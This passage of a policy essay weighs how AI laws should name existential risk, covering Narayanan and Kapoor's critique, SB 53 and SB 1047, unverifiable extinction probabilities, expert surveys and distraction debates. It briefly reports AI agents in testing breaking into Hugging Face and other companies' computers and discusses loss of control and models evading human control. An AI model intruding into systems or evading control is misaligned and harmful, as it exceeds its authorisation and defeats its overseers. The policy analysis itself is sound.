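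Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help however AI develops. Much of SB 53 consists of such measures. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply that calls their view of AI "deeply wrong", still accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

Resilience works only if people survive with enough power to rebuild. Hospitals can improve their computer security after an attack, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA before one, but neither measure could reverse a permanent loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the same defences make such a loss much less likely, which is plausible for attacks on computers and laboratories. Anyone who doubts that those defences would hold against a far more capable system has a better reason to want restrictions in advance.

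### Probabilities that nobody can check

A regulator normally justifies an expensive rule by comparing its costs with the harm it should prevent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is impossible for existential risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Extinction by AI has no comparable history and no precise model, so published estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

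A simple calculation shows how much depends on the estimate. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the annual risk of extinction. Count only the 8 billion people now alive, and value each life at $10 million. If *p* is the annual probability of extinction, the yearly benefit in dollars is:

0.1 × *p* × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^7) = 8 × 10^15 × *p*

The rule breaks even when *p* is about one in 8 million. At one in a million its benefit is $8 billion a year, and at one in 100 million only $80 million. A company challenging the rule in court could find an expert to support the lower figure, the agency could find one to support the higher, and the judge would have no evidence for choosing between them. At *p* = 1%, the benefit would be $80 trillion, which would justify almost any restriction. The benefit also depends on the rule removing a tenth of the risk, an assumption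 nobody can check either.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) makes a similar objection to risk-based regulation in general. Some AI technologies create deep uncertainty, in which no one can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. A regulator who calls this "risk" may make a political choice look like a measurement.

Defenders of forecasting have a partial answer. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can see whose predictions come true. That works for a forecast about next year's models but badly for extinction, because a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance looks equally reasonable every year that it doesn't happen, and if it did happen, no one would be left to check the forecast.

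The philosopher Huw Price gives a different answer in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. This is surely right about what deserves attention, but it is less helpful in deciding how much to restrict, because opponents of a restriction can also point to possible disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophe more likely. But their claim has to meet the same standard as the claim they criticise, and nobody can reliably estimate how probable it is.

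Asking more experts doesn't solve the problem. Saeri and 187 co-authors (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The result is therefore a poor basis for estimating the chance of extinction, though it does give legislators good reason to take AI seriously.

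Observation can still reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's intentions, a "speculative" risk because the true probability may turn out to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements settled the matter. They also argued that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 weaken this argument, because they were still in testing and nobody had trusted them with anything. But the break-in is little evidence of whether a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

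The lack of a probability estimate for existential catastrophe matters most for a power to halt a model, because using that power requires a finding that can withstand challenge at a hearing. It matters little for a duty to report that a model has escaped, since the developer only has to establish what happened.

### Lists that go out of date

SB 53's list of causes was a year old when Representative Trahan reportedly proposed requiring companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, which the list doesn't mention. Any closed list will have this problem. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that legal categories can be too crude even when new. Within a "high-risk" field such as insurance, one AI system may decide claims while another turns scanned forms into text.

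Fry is concerned about who chooses the categories. Deciding which risks count also means deciding whose interests matter, and she argues that these decisions tend to leave out people who already have little influence. A list written by specialists in weapons and computer security may cover both subjects well but omit workers dismissed by an automated system.

The obvious remedy is an open list like SB 1047's, which ended with "other grave harms". Developers would then be less sure which harms the law covers, which would be tolerable in a reporting law but much harsher in a criminal one.

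The objection is weakest against naming extinction, because extinction is an outcome and the term covers every way it could happen, including ways nobody has thought of. Congress's 2022 definition will never need a new entry, but for the same reason it gives developers no guidance on where to look for risks.

### Courts, parties and voters

In a law on existential risk, "human extinction" is a fairly clear term. Lawsuits are more likely over vaguer language, such as the "potential" for extinction in the 2022 Act, "mass casualties" in SB 1047 and the superintelligence ban's comparison with unspecified humans.

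Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars who opposed SB 1047 felt that the government was exceeding its authority by acting on the bill's "unstated premises". If so, leaving extinction out of the bill didn't prevent the objection, because opponents inferred the belief behind the bill and resented it anyway. This suggests that legislators motivated by existential risk may gain little by hiding their motive.

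Views on how a bill should describe the danger have not split consistently along party lines. The 2022 Act had sponsors from both parties, and a Republican White House opposed a Republican's bill in Utah. A bill's burden on business and the level of government that imposes it seem to matter more than the term it uses for the danger.

Warnings of extinction may interest voters less than campaigners hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect the danger with their own lives. Their tests of messages on 1,063 people supported emphasising closer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers come from organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and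 they published in November 2025, before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Their results concern how to win public support for a law, so a legislator could follow their advice in speeches and still put loss of control in the bill.

### Who gains from heavy duties

Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting how many companies can build advanced AI, a policy that might seem safest if such AI could end humanity. They argue that it gives enormous power to the companies that remain and makes thousands of products depend on the same few models and share their flaws. They compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread easily because so many people ran Microsoft Windows.

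A licence would have this effect more than a duty to publish would. A large company could hire lawyers to apply for the charter that the superintelligence bill would require more easily than a small one could. Developers that release their models openly would have an even harder time, because they couldn't recall copies if the department withdrew its approval. SB 53 has nearly the opposite effect, because its heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

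Industry support for regulation can look suspicious, as Anthropic's did for SB 53. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, so large developers don't always welcome laws about catastrophe. Legislators can reduce the advantage that regulation gives large companies by exempting small ones from paperwork, but the exemption would also cover a small laboratory with a dangerous model. Naming extinction affects this choice only indirectly, by making an expensive licence seem more reasonable.

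### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same year Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* that talk of the end of humanity diverts attention from harm that AI already causes. Such critics point to biased software in hiring and policing, and to workers whom AI replaces or monitors. These harms have identifiable victims, and legislators know much more about how to prevent them than human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise write that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses and worsening labour conditions matter far more than a takeover by machines.

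*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the complaint about distraction from current harms depends on two claims. The first is that talk of existential risk causes hype or increases the influence of technology executives, and the second is that these effects draw effort away from current harms. The first claim is doubtful in the case of investment hype, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that executives who argue for self-regulation could distract from current harms, as could people who explicitly play down those harms when they discuss future systems.

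Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

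| Experiment (2024) | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on existential risk | Effect on immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause it: +0.28 of a point out of 5 | Capability: +0.18 out of 5 |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Capability not rated separately | Impact: −0.42 out of 10; likelihood: +0.36 out of 10 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | Capability: +0.25 out of 5 | Capability: +0.12 out of 5; impact: +0.11 out of 10; likelihood: +0.07 out of 10 |

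Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. None of the June effects on immediate harms was significant after the same correction. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about discrimination or jobs.

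These results are not evidence about legislatures. A participant can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between superintelligence and hiring software. Participants also answered questions after reading a few headlines, while lobbying over a bill can last for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open how institutions set agendas, distribute funding and choose which experts to hear.

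The evidence on whether concern about extreme risk distracts lawmakers is mixed. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Interest in extreme risk clearly hasn't stopped them from working on other problems, although nobody can count the bills they might otherwise have written. In the EU, the Commission can already enforce the rules on the most advanced models, while legislators have postponed the duties for AI used in recruitment and credit scoring. Officials gave other reasons for the delay, so it doesn't prove distraction, but people rejected by biased hiring systems still have to wait for the protection those duties would provide.

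The critics' best example is the dispute over the EU's code of practice, whose drafters briefly made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. This kind of competition between risks arises when a law ranks them in one list, and separate duties would largely avoid it. For example, an employer can check its hiring software for bias while a different company tests whether its model helps people make weapons.

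### What experts expect of different legal measures

The RAND report *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were as ways to make developers reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

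The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They were not very optimistic about any category, and over the rounds they grew more sceptical that most were feasible. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

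These are the opinions of 24 experts in one country, who may have preferred measures they thought politicians would accept over those that would prevent the most deaths. They answered before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Illinois has since adopted mandatory annual audits, one of the categories the experts considered least promising, so political feasibility can change quickly. The adoption of audits doesn't show whether they will reduce the risk.

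Other surveys sound more hopeful, partly because they asked different questions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 measures, many of which they considered effective and technically feasible. A technically feasible measure may still have no chance of passing Congress. Peter Slattery, who worked on the study of 272 experts, told MIT Sloan that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down or spend enough on safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary.

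The RAND study's results are relevant to how legislators define dangers, although the study didn't examine the wording of definitions. A mandatory standard needs a precise term, but a programme that rewards people for disclosing risks can use a broad and slightly vague one, because a report about the wrong danger does little damage. If the experts are right that disclosure is the more promising approach, legislators can name dangers more broadly than they could in a law with heavy penalties.

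### Positions in between

Legislators can combine a broad term with a list that officials update. The EU comes closest to this, since experts can add a risk to the code without changing the Act. In the United States, Congress would have to clearly authorise an agency to add entries. Drug law provides a useful precedent. The Attorney General can temporarily ban a new substance to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though people can go to prison for breaking such a ban. An AI statute could name weapons and loss of control, set a test for adding further dangers, and require each addition to lapse after a year or two unless Congress confirmed it. An agency hostile to regulation could still refuse to add anything, so the original list would need to cover the dangers legislators already know about.

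Another compromise is to mention extinction only in the findings. This shows the legislature's motives, costs companies nothing and may guide a judge, as Recital 110 can in the EU. But findings can't give an agency a power that the rest of the statute doesn't, and an agency would be unwise to rely on them after *West Virginia v. EPA*. If sponsors expect a fight over the word anyway, they might prefer to put it in a provision with legal effect.

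The last option is to set duties by capability rather than outcome, as President Biden's order did and Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would. Nobody then has to estimate the probability of extinction or count hypothetical deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a capability is often harmful only in context, since a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. The objection is convincing for email but much less so for step-by-step help with a nerve agent, which has few innocent uses.

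Legislators who regulate AI by capability still have to think about outcomes. They would list deception but not chess because of what they believe deception could lead to. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill, as reported, leaves out evading human control. Its sponsors may have had good reasons, but that capability would have been harder to overlook if legislators had first written down loss of control as an outcome they wanted to prevent.
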